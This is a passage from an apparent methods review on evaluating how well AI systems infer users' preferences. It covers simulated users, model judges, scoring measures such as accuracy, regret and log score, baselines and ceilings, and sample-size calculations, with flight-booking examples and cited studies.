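An AI may infer a simulated user's preferences more easily when the same model plays the user, because both use words in the same way. Suppose half of all travellers want direct flights and half want early arrivals. In the simulation, travellers who want direct flights ask for something "convenient" 90% of the time, and the others do so 10% of the time. An AI that books a direct flight whenever it hears "convenient", and an early arrival otherwise, is right 90% of the time. If real travellers in the two groups use the word 60% and 40% of the time, the same AI is right only 60% of the time and will be far too confident in its choices.

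Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a mismatch matters in *BED-LLM*. In their method, a language model lists hypotheses about what it is trying to infer, predicts how a user would respond to various questions under each hypothesis, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. The model's predictions have an unfair advantage if the same model plays the user, so they also ran tests in which a different model answered.

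In Twenty Questions, BED-LLM beat prompting the model for a good question by an average of 37.4 percentage points, and its advantage persisted when a different model answered. Another experiment tested it on film preferences. OpenAI's o3 wrote 200 taste profiles based on real people's film ratings, and another model played each person and answered five multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the answering model rated how well they fitted the profile. BED-LLM again did better than plain prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the answerer came from different model classes.

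This is evidence that the method doesn't depend on a model predicting itself. One possible explanation is that plain prompting already works well when both models have the same ideas about film taste, leaving less room for improvement. But language models learn from much of the same text, so two models from different companies may still resemble each other more than either resembles a person. The answering model also graded the films, so if both models wrongly believed that people who like slow dramas also like silent films, the questioner would get a high score for a bad recommendation.

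Any model that judges an assistant can share the assistant's errors in this way. Airlines sometimes call a flight "direct" even though it lands on the way. If the assistant and the judge both use the word like this, the judge will approve a flight that our traveller would hate. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 also rated the service more generously than people did. Its ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% of the scale overall, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

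The results of automatic checks can also differ from people's judgments. τ-bench normally checks whether the shop's database ends up in the right state. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Either judgment can be wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may not know that the agent returned the wrong item, while the check may reject a solution that the customer is happy with.

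A flight-booking experiment with assigned preferences can avoid most of these problems, because a program can score the bookings. It needs a judge only for free text, such as a summary or a travel plan.

### Debugging and ranking

Simulated users are well suited to finding faults in a design before anyone is paid to take part. They can reveal that a menu has two equally good flights, that the AI never asks a question, or that the scoring program misreads an answer. They also make it cheap to run controls such as full disclosure and scrambled answers thousands of times. If an AI can't serve a polite traveller who recites her preference when asked, it will usually do no better with real ones. (Seshadri and colleagues' hardest tasks are a reminder that there can be exceptions.)

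Many researchers also use simulated users to rank AIs. The scores don't have to be accurate for this, since a ranking can be right even if every score is 15 points too high. But the simulator must inflate all the AIs' scores by about the same amount. An AI that waits for users to explain themselves gains more from a talkative simulator than one that asks good questions does, which may have happened with the patent summaries. The studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues each tested people with only one AI, so neither shows whether simulated users would produce the same ranking as people.

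Using several simulators from different model families makes a ranking more credible because it then doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but the simulators may still share faults, such as excessive politeness. There is clearer evidence that simulators can misestimate how often an AI would succeed with people. The same agent's success rate changed by up to 14 points between people and simulators in one study, and by nine points between two simulators in the other.

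### What to check with people

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing AIs broadly with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. Researchers should report whether the ranking and the main conclusions hold. For an experiment on hidden preferences, the human sample should include

- at least two AIs, preferably ones with similar simulated scores, so that the ranking gets a real test
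- both natural menus and conflict items
- some people with the same assigned preferences as the simulated travellers, so that only the kind of user differs, and some who act on their own preferences
- people of different ages, dialects and experience with AI, with enough in each group to report separately
- people's own verdicts on the AI's answers, wherever a model judge graded them
- nobody whose conversations the researchers used to improve the simulator.

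The sample needs more than a few dozen conversations, but it doesn't have to be huge. Suppose an AI books the right flight for 72% of simulated travellers and 60% of real ones. If the 60% comes from 400 independent conversations, its margin of error is about five points either way, which is small enough to confirm that the simulator was too easy. With 40 conversations, the margin is about 15 points, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether there was a gap.

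## Scoring recovery: measures, baselines and uncertainty

Suppose an AI books the right flight for 60% of real travellers. That score means little until the experimenter measures how often the travellers would repeat their own choices and how often the AI would be right without knowing anything about them. If those figures are 65% and 58%, the AI can hardly do much better, yet it has learned almost nothing about the travellers. The score also depends on what counts as a good answer.

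### Four measures

The simplest measure is accuracy on held-out menus:

accuracy = menus on which the AI picks what the person picked / all held-out menus

Suppose our traveller would pay up to $100 to avoid a stop, but an AI infers that she would pay only $40. Each held-out menu offers a direct flight and a cheaper one with one stop. The AI predicts her choice correctly on every menu if the direct flights cost $20 or $150 more, but on none if they cost $60 or $80 more. Its estimate is equally wrong in both cases, so the accuracy score depends as much on the menus as on the AI's estimate.

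With assigned preferences, the experimenter can also compare the AI's estimated weights, written θ̂, with the true ones:

distance = √[(θ̂₁ − θ₁)² + … + (θ̂ₖ − θₖ)²]

The AI can state its estimates, or the experimenter can fit weights to its bookings. Suppose the traveller's true weights are −1 for each $100 and −1 for each stop. The mistaken AI estimates −1 and −0.4, which is a distance of 0.6 from the true weights. Another AI estimates −2 and −2, a distance of 1.41, yet it books the right flight from every menu because doubling all the weights doesn't change which flight ranks first. The experimenter therefore has to fix the scale before measuring distance, for example by dividing each set of weights by its length, √(θ₁² + … + θₖ²). The distances are then 0.40 and 0.

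Units can still distort the result. If the experimenter records prices in dollars instead of hundreds of dollars, the mistaken AI's distance falls from 0.40 to 0.015, although it still estimates that a stop is worth $40 to her. Coding every feature from 0 to 1 makes the distances less arbitrary. Reporting the trade-off itself, an estimated $40 against a true $100, is clearer still.

Regret is the value the person loses by taking the AI's choice instead of her best option:

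regret = u(best option) − u(AI's choice)

If price is one of the features, the experimenter can convert regret into dollars. Suppose one AI chooses correctly on nine menus out of ten but on the tenth books a flight that is $400 worse for the traveller. Another AI is wrong on five of the ten, but by only $4 each time. The first AI is more accurate, at 90% against 50%, but its average regret is $40, compared with $2 for the second. Regret can mislead when researchers express it as a percentage of the best option's value, because the zero point of that value is arbitrary. For the traveller in the first section, who loses one unit of value per stop, a direct flight is worth 0, so calculating the percentage would require dividing by zero. Regret can also be low for an AI that has learned little about her preferences if the options on each menu are worth nearly the same to her.

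If the AI gives a probability for each option, the experimenter can use the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person chose:

log score = ln P(chosen option)

The score is 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty, and negative otherwise. The traveller who likes direct flights picks A, B and C from Menu 1 with probabilities of 9%, 67% and 24%. The table shows how three AIs would score on average if she chose from this menu many times.

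| Stated probabilities for A, B and C | Accuracy | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 9%, 67%, 24% | 67% | −0.83 |
| 1%, 98%, 1% | 67% | −1.53 |
| One third each | 33% | −1.10 |

Unlike accuracy, the log score penalises the second AI's overconfidence. But it ranks that AI below one with no information about her preferences, even though the second AI has identified her favourite flight. The log score therefore depends on how well an AI estimates a person's consistency as well as her preferences. If the AI gives zero probability to a flight she clicks by mistake, its average log score becomes minus infinity. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, caps the penalty for any one menu at 2 points.

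### Reference points

| Reference point | How to obtain it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Divide one by the number of options | Ruling out blind guessing |
| No-information baseline | Run the same AI with nothing about the person | Measuring what it gained from her |
| Average person | Predict the most common choice among the other participants | Ruling out knowledge of typical tastes |
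| Bayesian learner | Apply Bayes' rule to the evidence the AI saw | Judging how well the AI used that evidence |
| Human player | Put a person in the AI's place | Judging how hard the task is for people |
| Repeat-choice ceiling | Have the person choose from the same menus again | Judging how predictable she is |

The no-information baseline can differ from the average-person baseline because an AI may be wrong about what most people want. Suppose it expects travellers to take the cheapest flight, but most participants prefer to fly direct. After seeing one traveller take direct flights, the AI books them for her and beats its no-information baseline. But it has only learned what is typical, so predicting the most common choice would have done as well.

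### Dividing by people's own consistency

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) made the repeat-choice ceiling well known. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and again two weeks later. A language model predicted each person's answers from their interview.

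The best-known result is the simulations' accuracy score of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score is the AI's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers, not the share of answers the AI matched. On the same scale, simulations given only people's demographics scored about 70%.

The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports the raw figures, from which the last two columns below are calculated. "Gap closed" is the share of the distance between the most-common-answer baseline and the retest score that the model covers.

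| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by the retest | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by the retest corrects for people's inconsistency, but it gives 75% to a method that treats everybody alike. Subtracting the baseline as well fixes this:

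gap closed = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, the no-information baseline was 65% and the agent that saw earlier choices scored 74%. If we assume, for illustration, a ceiling of 85%, the agent closed (74 − 65) / (85 − 65) = 45% of the gap between baseline and ceiling. It would have closed 60% with a ceiling of 80% and 36% with a ceiling of 90%, so experimenters have to measure the ceiling to report such a figure.

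"Ceiling" is also a slightly misleading name, because an AI can predict a person's choices more accurately than she repeats them. The traveller who picks A, B and C with probabilities of 9%, 67% and 24% makes the same choice twice with probability 0.09² + 0.67² + 0.24² ≈ 51%. An AI that always predicts B is right 67% of the time, because its prediction doesn't add the random variation that a second choice would. If people repeat 85% of their choices between two options, the best possible accuracy ranges from 85%, if they are certain about most pairs and choose at random on the rest, to 92%, if they are equally uncertain about every pair. In the second case, the agent in the lottery experiment closed only a third of the gap.

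Park and colleagues also checked whether the simulations described individuals or a generic person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the actual person 61% of the time, but with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. When simulations used the interview and survey answers, agreement with the actual person rose to 73% and agreement with the uninformed simulation fell to 64%.

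The extra information did not improve predictions of choices that involved real money. In five economic games, such as dividing a sum with a stranger, the simulations with the most information missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.27 for simulations with only demographics and 0.28 for the sample average. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21. Some of what people do in these games is therefore predictable, but the model did not predict it from a two-hour interview.

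### Subtracting the average answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, are more sceptical of such simulations. They found six studies that compared simulated answers with each participant's answers across several questions, but none reported how accurately the average answer would have predicted them. They made this comparison with four public datasets, including the one from the digital-twin studies. In all four, the average of the other participants' answers was 1.1 to 2.9 points more accurate than the language model's predictions.

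The models had still learned a little about individuals. Predicting the average human answer to each question uses data that the models didn't have, and it avoids large errors by staying in the middle. Ahn and colleagues therefore subtracted that average from both the predictions and the answers, and measured the squared correlation between the remainders, which was between 1.8% and 10.8%. In the digital-twin data it was 4.4%, and it fell to almost zero when they compared each person's predictions with somebody else's answers.

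Noise explains only part of the shortfall. In a dataset where 2,057 people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61.2% of the variation around the average answers was stable, and the model's predictions accounted for 5.3%. Of those 61.2 points, 54.8 came from how a person answers particular questions and 6.4 from a person's general tendency to give higher or lower answers. Only the question-specific part matters for a booking experiment, because a traveller who rates all flights highly still has to choose between them. The model recovered about a tenth of this part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

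An AI can also reproduce how much answers vary across a population without matching individuals' answers. Training a model on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the share of variation it explained through question-specific differences fell from 4.3 points to 1.7.

These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, whose best simulations beat the most common answer by 13.5 points. Park and colleagues' newer model, long interviews and choice of questions may partly explain the difference. When Ahn and colleagues looked only at questions about support for policies, the model's question-specific predictions explained 13.4 points of the variation, compared with 0.4 points on the other questions. The General Social Survey also has many questions about political and social attitudes, which other answers predict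 well.

### A Bayesian learner and a human player

When experimenters assign the preferences, they can compute how much the evidence reveals about them. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) did this with a version of Lin and colleagues' flight game in which the AI sees choices but no messages. Each simulated user had a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of departure time, duration, stops and price. Excluding the user whose weights are all zero, this gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 users. In each of five rounds, the AI recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. After every round, the researchers tested the AI on 100 held-out menus without telling it the answers.

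The Bayesian learner started by treating all 624 sets of weights as equally likely and ruled out those that didn't fit the user's choices. The researchers also trained small language models on either the users' correct choices or the Bayesian learner's recommendations, including its mistakes.

| Who recommended the flights | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 37% | 37% |
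| Human players | 39% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 45% | 58% |
| Gemma 2, trained on correct choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2, trained on the Bayesian learner | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian learner | 58% | 81% |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time. After five choices, Gemini was right 51% of the time and the Bayesian learner 81%. The Bayesian learner's score shows that the choices contain enough information to do much better than Gemini did, which Gemini's score alone would not show. The language models tested are now obsolete, but a current model would need the same comparison.

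The human figure is a weaker reference point. The 720 players met only 48 of the 624 users, and the researchers scored them on the flights in the game instead of the 100 held-out menus. Many of the simulated users also had unusual preferences, such as for long and expensive flights, while players tended to default to the cheapest flight.

Asking an AI about its beliefs can give a different result from watching its bookings. Qiu and colleagues asked the untrained Gemma to rate the user's preference for each feature, then had a program book flights from those ratings. The program was right 48% of the time, compared with 37% when Gemma chose the flights itself. The models in BayesBench also had trouble using what they had inferred. The researchers compared weights too, after dividing each set by its sum to fix the scale. Taken literally, this method fails when positive and negative weights cancel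 out. Dividing by the vector's length avoids the problem.

A Bayesian learner's accuracy depends on its assumptions. This one assumed that users never make mistakes, so a single mistaken choice could permanently rule out the true weights. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), the learner's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% when one of the user's choices was random, and to 42% when three were. When people are inconsistent, an experimenter needs a learner that allows for noise, such as one that uses the choice rule from the first section.

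Qiu and colleagues saw this problem when 500 real people took the user's role. Participants rated their own preferences and then chose from five menus. Their choices matched their ratings only 60% of the time, and the trained language models predicted them better than the Bayesian learner did. (Some of the mismatch may come from converting ratings into weights, since a person who "strongly prefers" both low prices and direct flights hasn't said how she would trade one for the other.)

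The untrained models also did well with real people from the start, but they didn't improve over the rounds. Most people want cheap flights, and the models' initial predictions already reflected this. Restricting the simulated users to those with preferences that real participants had stated raised the untrained Gemma's accuracy from 37% to about 60%. The no-information baseline therefore has to be measured on the same population as the score.

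In a follow-up, Tsvilodub and colleagues measured how closely the trained models imitate the Bayesian learner. The Gemma model trained on the learner made the same recommendation as the learner 84% of the time, and the one trained on correct choices did so 69% of the time. To see why, the researchers estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and had a program choose flights from those beliefs. Agreement with the learner rose by 2 percentage points for the first model and 9 for the second. The model trained on correct choices apparently held information about users that it didn't use.

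The two models gave their recommended flight average probabilities of 74% and 72%, while the Bayesian learner gave its own recommendation 46%. The learner's figure understates its accuracy, which was 81%, because the formula behind it adds noise to the learner's choices. Comparing each model's confidence with its own accuracy is therefore more informative. The model trained on the learner had been right 76% of the time in the earlier study, close to its 74% confidence. The other had been right only 61% of the time, so its 72% was too high.

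### Close choices, missing preference

*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2026) shows how two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same AI. Its simulated investors divide a budget between two assets, each equally likely to be the one that pays out. Risk aversion makes an investor spread the money more evenly, while disappointment aversion gives extra weight to the worse outcome. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude each saw between 0 and 125 of an investor's choices and then recommended how to divide 25 new budgets. The researchers repeated each request 30 times.

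They measured the distance between the recommended and best divisions, the value lost, and the error in each preference. For the last of these, they worked out which preferences would best explain the AI's recommendations and calculated

error = |estimate − true value| / |true value|

For an investor with typical preferences, GPT-5's recommendations were on average within 5% of the best division after five choices, and 120 more choices didn't improve them. By that measure, it had learned nearly everything, but its implied disappointment aversion had not moved from the no-data baseline. With no data, GPT-5 recommended whatever maximised the expected return, which implies a disappointment aversion of zero. After 125 choices, the implied value was still near zero, while the true value was 0.1.

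The formula exaggerates this failure. An estimate of 0 for a true value of 0.1 is an error of 100%, but a disappointment aversion of 0.1 only lowers the weight on the better outcome from 50% to 48%. The error matters more for investors who strongly dislike disappointment, but GPT-5 also made little progress with most of them. Claude learned both preferences across most of the range.

Kim and colleagues summarise learning by dividing the error after 125 choices by the error after five. This ratio doesn't show how large the error is, since an AI whose error stays at 4% gets the same value as one whose error stays at 40%. Their comparison with three standard machine-learning methods is more convincing. Given the same choices, these methods kept improving for nearly all types of investor, so the choices contained the information that GPT-5 missed.

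### People and menus are both samples

An accuracy of p over n independent choices has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. For one traveller with 13 choices and an accuracy of 70%, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 13) ≈ 13 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 95%, which is too wide to show whether the AI understands her. If two equally good AIs each predict her 13 choices, one will often appear better by luck.

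Averaging over many travellers helps, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about menus. If P people all choose from the same M menus, the standard error of the average accuracy is roughly

SE = √[a²/P + b²/M + c²/(P × M)]

Here a is how much the AI's true accuracy varies between people, b is how much it varies between menus, and c is the remaining noise. Suppose a is 10 points, b is 15 and c is 42, which together fit an overall accuracy of 70%.

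| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 people, the same 13 menus for all | 4.3 points |
| 400 people, the same 13 menus for all | 4.2 points |
| 200 people, the same 52 menus for all | 2.2 points |
| 200 people, 13 different menus for each | 1.1 points |

Doubling the number of people in the second row barely reduces the standard error, because everyone still sees the same 13 menus, which may happen to be easy or hard for the AI. Giving each person different menus cuts the standard error to about a quarter of its size without requiring more choices. Treating the 2,600 choices in the first design as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points, which is nearly five times too small.

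Published intervals differ in which sources of variation they include. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cover only the randomness in the AI's answers, with the investor's past choices and the new budgets held fixed. Their intervals therefore don't show how much the results would change with other budgets. Qiu and colleagues allowed for variation between users, sets of menus and training runs. Their estimate of 37.0% for the untrained models has a 95% interval from 30.6% to 43.5%, although each model made more than 180,000 predictions. If these predictions had all been independent, the interval would have extended only 0.2 percentage points either way. Park and colleagues resampled both participants and questions in one of their tests, which is a simple way to include both sources of error.

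### How many people to recruit

It takes fewer people to compare two AIs, or an AI and its baseline, if both predict the same choices. Let d be the smallest difference in accuracy worth detecting and s the standard deviation of that difference from person to person. For an 80% chance of detecting d at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed is about

N = 7.84 × s²/d²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The value of s depends on how many menus each person sees. Suppose the AI's real advantage varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that on 30% of menus exactly one of the two predictions is right. With m menus per person, s² is about 0.10² + 0.30/m. The table shows what it takes to detect a difference of 5 points if everyone gets different menus.

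| Menus per person | People needed | Choices in total |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 104 | 1,352 |
| 26 | 68 | 1,768 |
| 52 | 50 | 2,600 |

Giving each participant more menus reduces the number of people needed, but with diminishing returns, and tired participants choose less carefully. Even with unlimited menus, the experiment would need 32 people, because real differences between people would remain. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. Measuring the ceiling also requires repeating some menus. A pilot study can supply rough values for s.

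### Fixing exclusions beforehand

Experimenters have good reasons to exclude participants who clicked at random, but they can't always tell them apart from participants the AI failed to understand. Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every traveller. After seeing the results, the experimenter drops everyone for whom it got fewer than seven of 13 choices right, assuming they weren't paying attention. This removes about 6% of the travellers and raises the average to 72%, although nobody was inattentive. That two-point increase is as large as some of the differences between models and baselines in this section.

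The experimenter should write down the exclusion rules before collecting any data, and base them on something other than the AI's score, such as a comprehension quiz. Whether to exclude inconsistent users is harder to decide. Qiu and colleagues found that all their models did better with the 40% of real users whose choices matched their stated preferences in at least four of five rounds. These users give a cleaner test of inference, but they don't represent the average customer, so the researchers were right to report the results for all users as well.

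The same applies to removing the AI's outputs. When a language model's set of recommendations implied an extreme preference, Kim and colleagues dropped it and drew another. They replaced up to 2.6% of each model's sets this way, but kept such results from the machine-learning methods. The rule favours the language models, so it can't explain why GPT-5 did worse than the machine-learning methods.

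Registering a plan in advance lets readers recognise later additions. Park and colleagues registered their main measures, and they state that they added the simulations combining interviews with survey answers afterwards. Their 72.8% comes from one of these additions, while their 69.4% for interviews alone comes from an analysis in the original plan.
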